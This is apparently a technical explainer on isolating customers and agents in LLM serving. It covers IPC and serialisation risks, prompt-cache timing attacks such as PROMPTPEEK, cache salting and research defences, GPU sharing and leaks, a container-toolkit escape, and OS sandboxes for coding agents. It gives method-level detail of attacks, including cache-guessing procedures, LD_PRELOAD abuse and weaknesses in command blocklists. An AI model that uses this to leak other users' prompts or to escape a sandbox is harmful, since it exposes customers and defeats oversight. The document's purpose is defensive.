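Speed is a smaller problem, but maintaining it takes engineering work. vLLM's msgpack code sends tensors (large arrays of numbers) above a size limit as separate messages, so that the receiver can use them without copying them. When the vLLM developer njhill (2025) avoided copying large pickled data, throughput rose from 59.55 to 70.15 requests per second, about 18%. The test used a small model on one GPU and a workload with unusually large internal messages, so most servers would gain less. It didn't compare pickle with a safer format.

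A data-only message can still carry a harmful command. For example, vLLM's API server can ask the engine to call methods on the workers. vLLM's developers call the development route that exposes this function "extremely dangerous" and keep it off by default, but the API server's code can still make such calls without that route. To stop an attacker who controls the API server, the engine would also need an allowlist of commands it accepts from that server.

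**Authenticated channels**, using HMAC, CURVE or TLS, stop outsiders from sending messages. They add a calculation to every message, and the operator has to distribute keys to every machine, as with Ray's token. They also protect only the channels to which developers add them. Corgea, a security company, lists two later flaws in TensorRT-LLM's handling of serialised objects, and a change in which NVIDIA's developers removed pickle from the code that passes model weights during reinforcement learning. It would be safer to both authenticate channels and remove pickle, so that someone with a stolen key still can't send a program.

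**Private memory handles** would suit Triton's problem. Linux can create shared memory that has no name and pass access to one chosen process over a local socket, so a remote attacker would have no name to steal or register. This should have almost no effect on speed, since the processes would use the memory as before. Triton's clients could still register their own regions by name, because only the link between the two halves of the backend would change. NVIDIA would need a different mechanism on Windows, which Triton also supports.

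**Separate user accounts** let the operating system refuse a process access to files and named memory. File permissions don't separate a server's processes if they all run under one account. This matters for vLLM's cache directories, because vLLM loads their contents without checking their integrity and some of the formats can run code. A front end with its own account could not plant a file there for the workers to load. The operator has to decide which accounts may use each shared file, memory region and GPU. Common deployment settings can weaken this separation. For example, vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* has operators give the container access to the host's shared-memory area for fast networking between GPUs. Separate accounts would not have stopped the Triton attack, because the server needed permission to open the region for its own work.

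The boundary between the front end and the engine is a better place to start than the boundaries between workers. The same guide tells operators to put the model on every machine or on storage that all of them can reach, so an attacker who takes over one machine can probably copy the weights without attacking the rest. The front end handles images and text from strangers and doesn't need the weights to do so. vLLM already no longer uses pickle by default on the link between the front end and the engine. Limiting the commands that the engine accepts over that link would probably improve security more than encrypting traffic between workers that all hold the same model.

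## Can customers who share one inference server be kept apart?

Securing the links between a server's processes doesn't separate the customers whose requests those processes handle together. Customers may also share a prefix cache, and one customer can test guesses about what another has sent by measuring how quickly the server responds. An operator can stop this by giving each customer a separate part of the cache. Doing so loses the memory and computation savings from sharing, which are small for some services and large for others. Several research groups have tried to keep most of these savings by protecting only the private text.

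### How the cache finds a match

vLLM cuts a prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and looks up each block by its hash. A hash is a short number computed from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody can find two inputs that share one. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the hash of each block covers its own tokens and the hash of the block before it. So H1 = hash(block 1), H2 = hash(H1, block 2) and H3 = hash(H2, block 3), and H3 depends on all 48 tokens up to that point.

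When a request arrives, the server computes these hashes in order and reuses the stored keys and values up to the first block it can't find. It reuses only full blocks, so if blocks held four tokens and two prompts began with the same ten tokens, the second request would reuse two blocks, or eight tokens. SGLang stores its cache as a tree of tokens instead, so a match can end at any token.

A customer can tell when a prefix was cached because the first word of the reply comes sooner. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed vLLM 0.26.0 with a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU. With a prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the server computed everything and 32.8 milliseconds when the prefix was cached. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. These times come from the server's own counters, so a remote attacker would see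 the same gap less clearly because of network delays.

An attacker can test a guess about another customer's prompt by sending the guess and checking whether the first token arrives early. The server then caches the guess too, so the attacker learns nothing by repeating it soon afterwards.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap grew with prefix length and model size, and shrank on a faster GPU. On a busy server it almost vanished, because requests spent most of their time waiting in the queue.

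### PROMPTPEEK

Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented the PROMPTPEEK attack in *I Know What You Asked* at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. The attack used the order in which replies came back, though later papers often describe it as measuring the time to the first token.

SGLang's default scheduler served waiting requests with the longest cached match first. Suppose a victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are". The attacker's own language model proposes likely next words, such as "an", "a" and "the". The attacker then sends three groups of requests:

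1. Many copies of a dummy prompt, "Imagine you are %", which occupy the GPU and put that prompt in the cache.
2. The candidates, "Imagine you are an", "Imagine you are a" and "Imagine you are the", which have to wait.
3. More copies of the dummy prompt.

The waiting dummies now match four cached tokens. The candidate "Imagine you are an" also matches four, because the victim's prompt is in the cache, while the wrong candidates match only three. The scheduler therefore serves the right candidate before the second group of dummies and the wrong candidates after that group. The attacker adds "an" to the recovered text and starts on the next token.

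Wu and colleagues tested this with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100 GPU. They report a 95% success rate when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, but this is an average over three sets of prompts and counts partial recoveries. Of 1,333 prompts, they recovered 1,075 completely and 236 in part. When the attacker already knew the template and wanted only the words the user had filled in, they recovered 1,318 completely. In one example, 60 guesses revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height.

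The attack needed more requests than those counts suggest, because they leave out the dummy requests. Each group of dummies had to be larger than the server's batch limit of 16, so an attacker testing one guess per round needed at least 34 dummies for each guess. The dummies took little computation, since each requested only one token of output, but a provider that limits or monitors requests could notice them.

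The attack also worked only while the victim's prompt stayed in the cache. In a separate test with simulated users who each sent a request about every four and a half minutes, the length of the recovered prompts held steady up to 200 users, then fell as other requests pushed the victim's prompt out of the cache. Wu and colleagues didn't test a public cloud, where the attacker's request may reach a different GPU from the victim's.

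### The vLLM advisory

In May 2025, vLLM's maintainers published an advisory on the same kind of leak, CVE-2025-46570. OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* describes a test of how well timing separates cache hits from misses, using vLLM 0.5.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The test measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.571 for a one-token prefix and 0.99 for eight tokens. The advisory says an attacker can "reasonably distinguish" hits from misses even with a one-token prefix, which overstates a result so close to chance.

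The testers had also reduced the block size to two tokens. With the default of 16, an attacker gets no signal until every token in a block is correct. Addagada estimates that there are about 10^83 possible 16-token blocks, which is too many to recover free text by trying every combination.

Larger blocks give much less protection to forms and templates. If an application always sends "Show transactions for account <n> in <month>", the attacker knows everything except the account number and the month. For a given month, an eight-digit account number leaves 100 million possibilities, or far fewer if the attacker knows which branch issued it. Checking whether a particular account number is in the cache takes one request if the attacker can fill in the rest of the block. Addagada also describes InputSnatch, an earlier attack that rebuilt such prompts field by field and recovered the disease in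 62% of cases under realistic limits on time and request rate.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates the flaw 2.6 out of 10 and lists version 0.9.0 as fixed. However, the fix was an optional setting called cache_salt, and customers still share one cache unless somebody uses it. A vulnerability scanner that checks version numbers will pass any later release, whether or not the setting is used. Addagada's measurements, taken 17 minor versions later, show that the timing gap remains.

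### How a salt separates customers

A salt is an extra value that goes into a hash to change the result. vLLM adds it to the first block only:

- H1 = hash(salt, block 1)
- H2 = hash(H1, block 2)

Suppose two clinics send the same prompt, one with the salt "k7" and the other with "p2". Their first hashes differ because the salts differ. Each later hash includes the one before it, so all the later hashes differ too, even though the tokens are the same. Neither clinic's requests can match the other's cache entries, so neither can use its own reply times to learn what the other has cached. Requests with the same salt still share cache entries.

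This depends on the hash function. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256 by default, and nobody knows how to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Operators can choose a faster function, xxHash, but according to the vLLM project, this makes such collisions more likely and could leak private information between tenants.

vLLM reads the salt from the request, so whoever sends the request chooses it. If customers can reach the server directly and the salts are their company names, an attacker can simply type in a competitor's name. The operator's gateway should therefore set the salt after authenticating the customer and overwrite any value that the customer supplied. Addagada proposes computing it with HMAC from the customer's identity and a secret key on the server, so that no customer can work out another's. In a small benchmark this added about 1.3 microseconds per request.

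If nobody sets a salt, all the unsalted requests share one cache. The AI provider Tinfoil chose a safer fallback. As Verma and Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Architecting secure prompt caching*, explain, its service derives a salt from the customer's API key when the customer's software doesn't send a secret of its own. Their list of possible scopes shows how much depends on what the salt is made from:

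| Source of the salt | Who shares cache entries |
|---|---|
| None | All customers |
| Organisation's ID | Everyone in the organisation |
| User's ID | One user, across sessions |
| Customer's ID and a secret held by the user's software | One user, across sessions, and the provider can't test guesses |
| Customer's ID and a secret for one session | One session |

The last two rows address the threat from the provider's own staff, which most providers leave aside. Tinfoil has to know its customers' API keys to bill them, so if the salt were made only from the key, Tinfoil could test guesses against a customer's cache.

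### Why an organisation's salt isn't enough

Large providers commonly separate organisations or accounts. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 API providers and detected caching at eight and cache sharing among all customers at seven. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, it found sharing only within an organisation, as Anthropic and OpenAI had documented. Pennas and colleagues report that Anthropic has since narrowed sharing to the workspace, a subdivision of an organisation.

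Suppose a software company sells an assistant to 50 clinics and runs it all through one account with a model provider. The provider treats the 50 clinics as one organisation, so it gives their requests the same salt. Each clinic can then test guesses about the other 49 clinics' patients. The provider can't fix this alone because it doesn't know which clinic each request came from.

The software company does know, and can supply a different salt for each clinic if the provider accepts one. Otherwise it can put a random identifier for each clinic or session at the start of the prompt, as NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends. The identifier changes the first block and therefore every later hash, as a salt does. The company's own software has to add the identifier, because an attacker who could write the whole prompt could copy someone else's.

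### What separation costs

vLLM's documentation says that salting offers protection "without compromising performance". Computing the salted hash is indeed almost free. The cost comes from storing and computing the same text again for each customer.

For each token, the cache needs this many bytes:

2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. KV heads are the parallel sets of keys and values in each layer, and head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, its cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token.

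Suppose 100 customers use an application whose instructions take up 2,000 tokens. With sharing, the server stores the instructions once, in about 0.66 GB. If each customer has a different salt, it stores 100 copies, which take about 66 GB. When Pennas and colleagues ran this model on two H100 GPUs, they had 56.6 GB left for the whole KV cache. One shared copy would use just over 1% of that space, while 86 separate copies would fill it and leave no room for the customers' conversations.

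In practice the server would discard the least recently used copies and recompute them when those customers returned. If only ten customers were active at a time, their copies would need 6.6 GB, which is easier to fit in memory. But even with unlimited memory, the server would have to process the 2,000 tokens again for each customer's first request, for a total of 200,000 tokens instead of the 2,000 needed if all customers shared one copy.

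The documentation's claim therefore holds only where customers have little text in common. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured cache reuse within and between users. In one set of multi-turn chats, reuse was 31% within users and 9% between them, so salting would preserve most of the benefit. In a set of task prompts, reuse was zero within users and 63% between them, so salting would remove all of it. The paper also found that, with realistic overlap between users, separate caches increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

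Addagada suggests adding the salt after the shared instructions instead of at the start. The server would keep one copy of the instructions, and each customer's hashes would differ from the first private block onwards. For 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada estimates from the earlier timings that the first token would take 41.2 milliseconds, which would preserve 93% of the saving from full sharing. Addagada did not test this on a working system, and vLLM has no setting for where the salt goes.

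Late salting would also leave the instructions open to guessing. That does no harm if everyone on the server uses the same application, but competing companies on one server may want to keep their instructions secret. They would need one salt per company at the start and another per user after the instructions. This seems the most promising design for applications built on templates, because the developer knows where the shared text ends and software doesn't have to infer what is private.

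### SafeKV: sharing what looks harmless

Two research systems try to decide automatically which entries customers may share. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, classifies each entry based on its content. Every new entry starts out private to the user who created it. A set of rules looks for obvious patterns such as email addresses, and a small language model then checks what the rules didn't catch. If the small model's result is uncertain, the large model already running on the server decides, using the recent conversation as context. Entries that pass become available to everyone. The checks run in the background, so they don't delay the reply, but other users can't reuse an entry until its checks are finished.

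Chu and colleagues built SafeKV into SGLang and tested it on eight H20 GPUs with prompts that contained personal data. In multi-turn chats, the first token took 50% longer with complete separation than with full sharing on a large Qwen model, and 118% longer on DeepSeek-R1. With SafeKV, it took 12% and 34% longer. SafeKV also processed between 1.36 and 2.66 times as many tokens per second as complete separation. In more than 94% of the periods tested, on average, the attacker couldn't reliably tell cache hits from misses.

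The remaining leaks come mostly from text that the checks wrongly pass as harmless. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary prompts, but only about 50% accurate on longer ones where the context made something sensitive. The large model did much better on those, but it receives only the cases that the small model classifies with low confidence, so the small model's high-confidence mistakes go through. The detectors also focus on personal data, so they may not flag a company's source code, which Addagada considers one of the more valuable targets.

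As a backstop, SafeKV makes a block private again if its access pattern looks like an attack. It checks this by dividing the number of different users by the number of hits. In one part of the paper, a block becomes private when this ratio rises above a threshold, and in another, when it falls below a threshold. The published test seems to use the second rule. In that test, the attacker could distinguish hits from misses for a while before the rule was triggered, after which the attacker's AUC fell to about 0.5.

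### CacheSolidarity: sharing until two users meet

CacheSolidarity, also titled PrefixWall, tracks who uses each cached block and ignores the block's content. Suppose one user sends a template followed by the name Alice, and a second sends the same template followed by Bob. The second user reuses the cached template, and the system flags the last block they share. When a third user sends the template, reuse stops at the flag unless the next block belongs to that user. The third user can therefore reuse the template but can't test whether another user followed it with "Alice".

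Pennas and colleagues added this to vLLM 0.8.5. Their main test ran a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100. Ten users, one of them an attacker, sent a combined ten requests a second. The system added 0.007 milliseconds per request and 32 bytes per cache entry. On average, the time to the first token and the cache hit rate stayed within 5% to 10% of full sharing. Compared with complete separation, the system had up to 70% more reuse and up to 30% lower latency.

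The flag prevents some reuse unnecessarily. If two users' prompts diverge early, a third user can't reuse anything past that point, even if the third shares much more harmless text with the first. An optional component turns the protection off when the server is too busy for timing to reveal anything. It relies on measurements the operator must make beforehand for each combination of model and GPU.

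Even when the protection is always on, the system can't protect a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier block to flag. It also can't stop an attacker who guesses correctly before anyone else has shared the template. Using guesses from a general language model, Pennas and colleagues estimate that an average of 3.2% of the prompts with secrets in four sets of real prompts were open to a correct first guess. An attacker who already suspects that a particular person is a patient needs only one guess, so the risk to that person could be much higher.

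Pennas and colleagues also compared their system, CacheSolidarity, with SafeKV and found that both protected about 96% to 97% of prompts. Their speed comparison is less reliable. SafeKV's code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version, and on the A100 its small model had to share a GPU with the main one. Its checks took 2.6 seconds on average, compared with about 0.12 seconds in Chu and colleagues' tests. When Pennas and colleagues gave the small model its own GPU, SafeKV's speed came much closer to CacheSolidarity's. They recommend full separation over either system for customers who need complete protection from these leaks.

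### Sharing the cache but hiding the speed

A third approach lets everyone share the cache but delays some replies. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive prefix. By default, the first gets a normal reply. If the user quickly tries a second, Mirage delays replies so that they arrive about as late as a slow uncached one. It delays the whole stream of tokens by the same amount, since releasing them in a burst would reveal the delay. It also shuffles replies to simultaneous guesses, which removes the ordering that PROMPTPEEK relied on.

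The delayed user waits at least as long as they would with a separate cache, but the GPU doesn't repeat the computation and can serve someone else. In tests with 500 prompts on SGLang, Yan and Zhang reduced the success of three published attacks almost to that of guessing, and the server handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches. The main weakness is the free first guess. Mirage counts anonymous users together but each authenticated account separately, so an attacker with many accounts appears to get one free guess from each.

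### What customers still share

Even perfect salting only controls which cache entries a request can match. An attacker who takes over a GPU worker can still read every customer's data in that worker's memory. Customers also share cache space, so one who sends enough long prompts can push out everyone else's entries.

Salts don't protect semantic caches either. These caches store complete answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough in meaning to an earlier question. As Addagada points out, a salt can't make two similar questions less similar, so the operator has to keep a separate index for each customer.

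Ordinary bugs can also mix up customers' data. Wu and colleagues recall that OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after some users saw the titles of other people's chats. The cause was a bug in a library that reused a shared pool of database connections. A cache salt would not have prevented it. To contain such bugs in an inference server, an operator has to stop customers from sharing its processes, for example by giving each customer a separate server.

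## What does it cost to give each customer a separate server?

The main drawbacks of running a separate copy of the inference server for each customer are that every copy needs its own weights and each GPU works on smaller batches. The operator can do this without changing the server's code, and customers no longer share a cache or processes. A gateway checks who is calling and forwards the request to the right copy, although a routing mistake could still send a prompt to the wrong one.

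### Weights and batches

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Ten customers can share one copy, but giving each a private server takes 1.4 TB for the weights alone. NVIDIA's B200 GPU has 183 GB of usable memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*), so one copy fits on one GPU and leaves 43 GB. Llama 3 70B's KV cache needs 327,680 bytes per token, so 43 GB holds about 131,000 tokens. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter shrinks each copy to 35 GB, but ten private servers still need ten times as much memory for weights as one shared server.

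A less obvious loss is that customers on separate servers can't share batches. To produce the next token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can use one read for every request in the batch. In Asad and Grunseid's tests without encryption, one B200 running an 8-billion-parameter model produced 3,828 tokens per second with 16 simultaneous requests and 11,137 with 64. At those rates, four customers with 16 active requests each would get 11,137 tokens per second in total from one shared GPU and about 15,300 from four private ones, which is 37% more output from four times the hardware.

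The waste is greater when a customer sends little traffic. On eight B200s, a model with 229 billion parameters produced 173 tokens per second for a single request and 6,042 for 128 simultaneous requests. A customer who sends one request at a time would occupy all eight GPUs but get less than 3% of the output they can produce with 128.

Shutting down idle servers saves hardware but makes the next request wait. In *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) took 19 seconds to restart a server with a 14-billion-parameter model on an H100. They also let a running server and its backup share one copy of the weights by mapping the same GPU memory into both, so the backup needed only about 600 MiB of its own. They built this for crash recovery, where both processes have the same owner. To use it for separate customers, an operator would have to share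 only the weights and make them read-only. It would not work across GPUs or hardware partitions with separate memory.

### Sharing a GPU between servers

Separate server processes can still run on the same GPU. The options differ in how much hardware they leave in common.

| Method | Memory | How far a crash spreads | What neighbours can slow down or time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate address spaces | Usually one process | Everything on the GPU | No reserved share |
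| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Separate address spaces | Usually every process on the GPU | Compute, cache and memory | 60 contexts per GPU by default |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Separate hardware slices | One partition | The link to the host and some driver work | Up to seven partitions, in fixed sizes |
| Passthrough | Separate GPUs | Usually one virtual machine | Host memory | Whole GPUs |
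| Confidential computing | Also encrypted against the host | As for the GPU or partition used | As for the GPU or partition used | Whole GPUs, or MIG partitions on some models |

Time-slicing is the default way to share a GPU. The GPU runs work from one process, then from the next, and each process has its own address space. But one customer can fill the memory or delay the others' work. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* describes the method as sharing "without isolation". Operators can add software that limits each process's memory and computation. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) found that this software typically reduced throughput by 10% to 20% and enforced its computation limits with 85% to 93% accuracy.

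NVIDIA's MPS runs work from several processes at the same time, which helps when no single process can keep the GPU busy. It keeps their address spaces separate but puts their work into a shared GPU context, which a serious fault in any process can destroy. Liu and colleagues triggered 14 kinds of fault, and 12 of them killed a neighbouring process. One was an attempt to access memory outside the program's range. A hostile customer who can run their own GPU code could therefore crash other customers' processes, while one who can only send prompts would first have to find a bug in the server. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, a fault can also spread to a second GPU if some process uses both.

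Liu and colleagues then added fault isolation to MPS by adding about 1,000 lines to the part of NVIDIA's driver whose source code is published. The new code redirects a bad memory access to a dummy page and stops the process responsible. It contained all seven memory faults that had spread, and a neighbouring server kept its normal speed. NVIDIA's closed firmware handles the other five faults, so the researchers could not contain them and instead switched to a backup server, with an outage of 355 milliseconds.

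NVIDIA has since added its own partial protection. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* explains that, from driver version r610, an operator can give each process exclusive use of some of the GPU's compute units, so the driver can identify which process caused a fault in one of them. But a busy process then can't use units that another process leaves idle.

### Hardware partitions

MIG divides one GPU into partitions with their own compute units, cache and memory. When NVIDIA (2020) introduced it, the company told cloud providers that one client could not affect another's work or scheduling.

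Fixed partition sizes waste some of the GPU. Red Hat's *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* lists the options for an A100 with 40 GB. Seven of the smallest partitions, at 5 GB each, leave 5 GB unused, and even the largest partition has only 98 of the chip's 108 compute units. An operator also can't enlarge a partition while its customer is using it. These limits may be acceptable for small models. A B200 divided seven ways would give each customer at most 26 GB, enough for an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes 16 GB, and a modest cache. The 140 GB model would need the whole GPU, so partitioning would save nothing.

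Partitions still share the connection to the host, and *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes that one customer's heavy traffic on this connection can slow down the others. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) used similar interference to attack NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. After a GPU program reads the same page of the processor's memory 256 times, the driver moves that page to the GPU. All the partitions share this driver, so a neighbour's activity delays the move. By timing the delays to their own pages, the researchers could identify a neighbour's language model with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate the length of its input to within 4.6 tokens on average.

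NVIDIA said that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse. That is fair for a customer who wants to keep prompt text secret, since the attack doesn't reveal any words. But the attack still leaks more than NVIDIA's original description of MIG would lead a customer to expect.

### A whole GPU in a virtual machine

With passthrough, a virtual machine controls a physical GPU directly, and the host's hardware stops that GPU from reading memory that belongs to other virtual machines. A passed-through GPU can't serve a second virtual machine, but NVIDIA sells vGPU software that lets several virtual machines take turns on one GPU, up to ten on an A100 in NVIDIA's comparison.

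*MaLV-OS* (Bitchebe and Balmau, 2025) found that passthrough, despite its reputation for near-native speed, slowed model training on old V100 GPUs by 13% on average and 37% in the worst case. Bitchebe and Balmau attribute the worst result to preparing images on the CPU, which a text model doesn't need. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that a virtual machine added 1.8% to 5.4% overhead when running language models on CPUs alone. The overhead of serving text from a current GPU is probably closer to the second range.

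Even customers on different GPUs may share the host's memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an attacker's GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in host memory and time each read. The reads slowed while a model on another GPU was writing to host memory. The researchers could use the duration of the slowdown to rank replies by length almost perfectly and, for models that refuse requests briefly, to tell refusals from answers with up to 95.5% accuracy.

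The attack works only if the victim writes to host memory continuously, as a server does when part of its model runs on the CPU. A production set-up with vLLM, which wrote in bursts, showed no measurable leak. The full attack also failed on about a third of newly started victim processes. Song and colleagues demonstrated the leak between processes, containers and user accounts. A virtual machine probably wouldn't stop it, because the contention occurs in the memory hardware. Placing customers on separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the leak.

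### Confidential computing

All these methods require the customer to trust the operator, whose host software can normally read a virtual machine's memory. Confidential computing encrypts that memory with keys the host never has, and also encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU. Before sending any data, the customer can check a signed report of the software the machine has loaded. NVIDIA says its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can combine this with MIG partitions.

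Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured the speed of this arrangement but did not test its security. The results depended mostly on software:

| Set-up on B200 GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, SGLang as released | 34% to 39% |
| One GPU, SGLang with patches, in most tests | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, long replies | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long replies | About 3% |
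| Eight GPUs, short replies | About 14% |

Encryption accounts for little of the loss on one GPU. Normally the server copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode the server must wait for that copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. The patches move the copying to a separate thread. With several GPUs, some loss remains because the GPUs have to encrypt what they send each other.

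Two other penalties fall mainly on small customers. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty on H200 GPUs was greatest for small batches, which are typical of a private server with little traffic. Loading the weights also takes longer. At the rates Asad and Grunseid measured, copying 140 GB to the GPU would take about 40 seconds instead of 3, or 14 at the faster rate they measured in another test. An operator who starts servers only when customers need them would face this delay at every start.

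### Data left in memory

Separate address spaces don't help if a GPU fails to clear its memory between programs. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) described this flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Each compute unit has a small, fast local memory, and on these GPUs an attacker could read what the previous program had left there with fewer than ten lines of code.

On an AMD graphics card, this leaked about 181 MB for each query to a 7-billion-parameter model. The leaked data included the input to the model's last layer. Because the model's weights were public, the attacker could rerun that layer and recover the words of the reply. The researchers had replaced one of the server's calculations with a more conventional version to simplify the demonstration. NVIDIA said its GPUs were not affected.

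The host's memory needs clearing too. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test that put sixteen marked strings into prompts for a model running partly on a GPU. A snapshot of the host's memory contained nine of them after one request, and all sixteen after two more requests to the same server process. An operator who reassigns a machine should therefore stop the old customer's process and clear both GPU and host memory, instead of passing a running server to the next customer.

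### The host's GPU software

Many operators put each customer's server in a container and use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to connect it to a GPU. The toolkit runs partly on the host with full administrator rights, so a flaw in it can undo the separation between customers, however well the GPU is divided.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes such a flaw from 2025, CVE-2025-23266, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. While setting up a container, the toolkit started a helper program on the host that inherited settings from the customer's container image. One of these settings, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program as it starts. With three lines of build instructions, an attacker could create an image that contained a malicious library and pointed LD_PRELOAD to it, and the helper would run the library as administrator of the host.

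This attack requires a service that lets customers supply their own containers, so a customer who can only send prompts to an operator's server cannot carry it out. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) records another in versions up to 1.19.0, rated 8.5, in which an attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it and before the toolkit used it. Wiz recommends putting at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between different customers' containers.

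### Who should pay for a private server?

The cost is easiest to justify for small models, since several copies fit on one GPU. A separate server can also make sense for a large customer, because a customer who already keeps dozens of requests active would gain much less than a small one from sharing a batch with other customers. In the eight-GPU test, increasing the number of simultaneous requests from one to eight multiplied output by about five, but increasing it from 64 to 128 added only 45%.

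For medical or other regulated data, a breach may cost more than idle GPUs. Passthrough with one customer per GPU is a reasonable choice if the customer trusts the operator, and confidential computing is worth adding if the customer doesn't. MPS is a poor choice for customers who run their own code because, even with the newer protections, one customer's program can still crash another's.

Private servers make little sense for a service with many small customers and one large model. If the 50 clinics from the earlier example each had their own copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, they would need 7 TB for weights and 50 B200s, most of them idle between appointments. The operator would lose nearly all the savings from sharing a server. A shared server with a different cache salt for each clinic is more practical, though it leaves their data together in the workers' memory. The operator can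 still offer a private server to any clinic that needs one and will pay for the GPU.

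## Can a sandbox be put around an agent built without one?

Claude Code, Cursor, Zed and the Windows version of Codex first ran an agent's commands on the developer's machine without a sandbox. All four now have a sandbox that the operating system enforces. These sandboxes interrupt the user less than constant approval prompts did. But they cover mainly shell commands, and by default those of Codex and Claude Code let commands read most of the machine.

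### Why approval prompts were not enough

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before each write, shell command or network connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, one of which reviewed 290 public misuse reports and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions.

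Lists of forbidden commands are also weak. One study in the survey tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* traces the problem to the agent runtime, which can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor or control what the command does once it launches other programs. The operating system, however, can apply the same limits to all of those programs.

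### What the operating system can enforce

| Mechanism | System | What it limits | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | macOS | Files by path or pattern, system calls, network connections | Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, Zed |
| Bubblewrap | Linux | Which files a program sees or can change, and whether it has a network connection | Codex, Claude Code, Zed |
| Landlock | Linux | File access | Cursor, and Codex as a fallback |
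| seccomp | Linux | Which system calls a program can make | Codex, Cursor, and Claude Code as an option |

On Linux, developers have to combine mechanisms. For example, a seccomp filter can block a type of system call, but can't easily block it only for certain files.

*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains why Cursor chose Seatbelt on macOS. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Chrome still depends on it. OpenAI also wanted to keep the developer's existing tools, and its *Inside the Codex sandbox* notes that reproducing a customised laptop in a container takes work and that some tools must run on the host.

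All these mechanisms leave the agent's commands on the host's kernel, so a kernel bug could still defeat them.

### Adding the limits to one build

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to update a web application and run its build. The build downloads packages from the npm registry, some of them private, and fetches a shared file from a private GitHub repository through GitHub's API. It uses two access tokens stored in the environment variables NPM_TOKEN and GH_TOKEN. Without a sandbox, the agent's commands can also read the developer's SSH keys, change any of the developer's files and contact any server.

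The developer begins by limiting writes. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can write to the project directory and a temporary directory by default. This is enough to edit the code and install the project's packages, but npm also keeps a download cache in the home directory, so the developer allows writes to the cache too. The commands can still read the SSH keys and upload them.

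Limiting reads is harder because compilers and build tools read libraries and settings from all over the machine. OpenAI says restricting Codex's reads to the project directory would break many ordinary workflows, and accepts that some files containing API keys may remain readable. In Claude Code, the developer can block reads from the home directory, then allow the project, the npm cache and anything else in it that the build needs, such as a copy of Node.js. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block.

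Read limits can also delay the start of a command. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes rules such as "deny every .env file" (these files often hold passwords). On Linux and Windows, Codex has to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and a deeper search takes longer. Cursor has a similar problem on Linux, where finding and hiding ignored files is the slowest part of setting up the sandbox.

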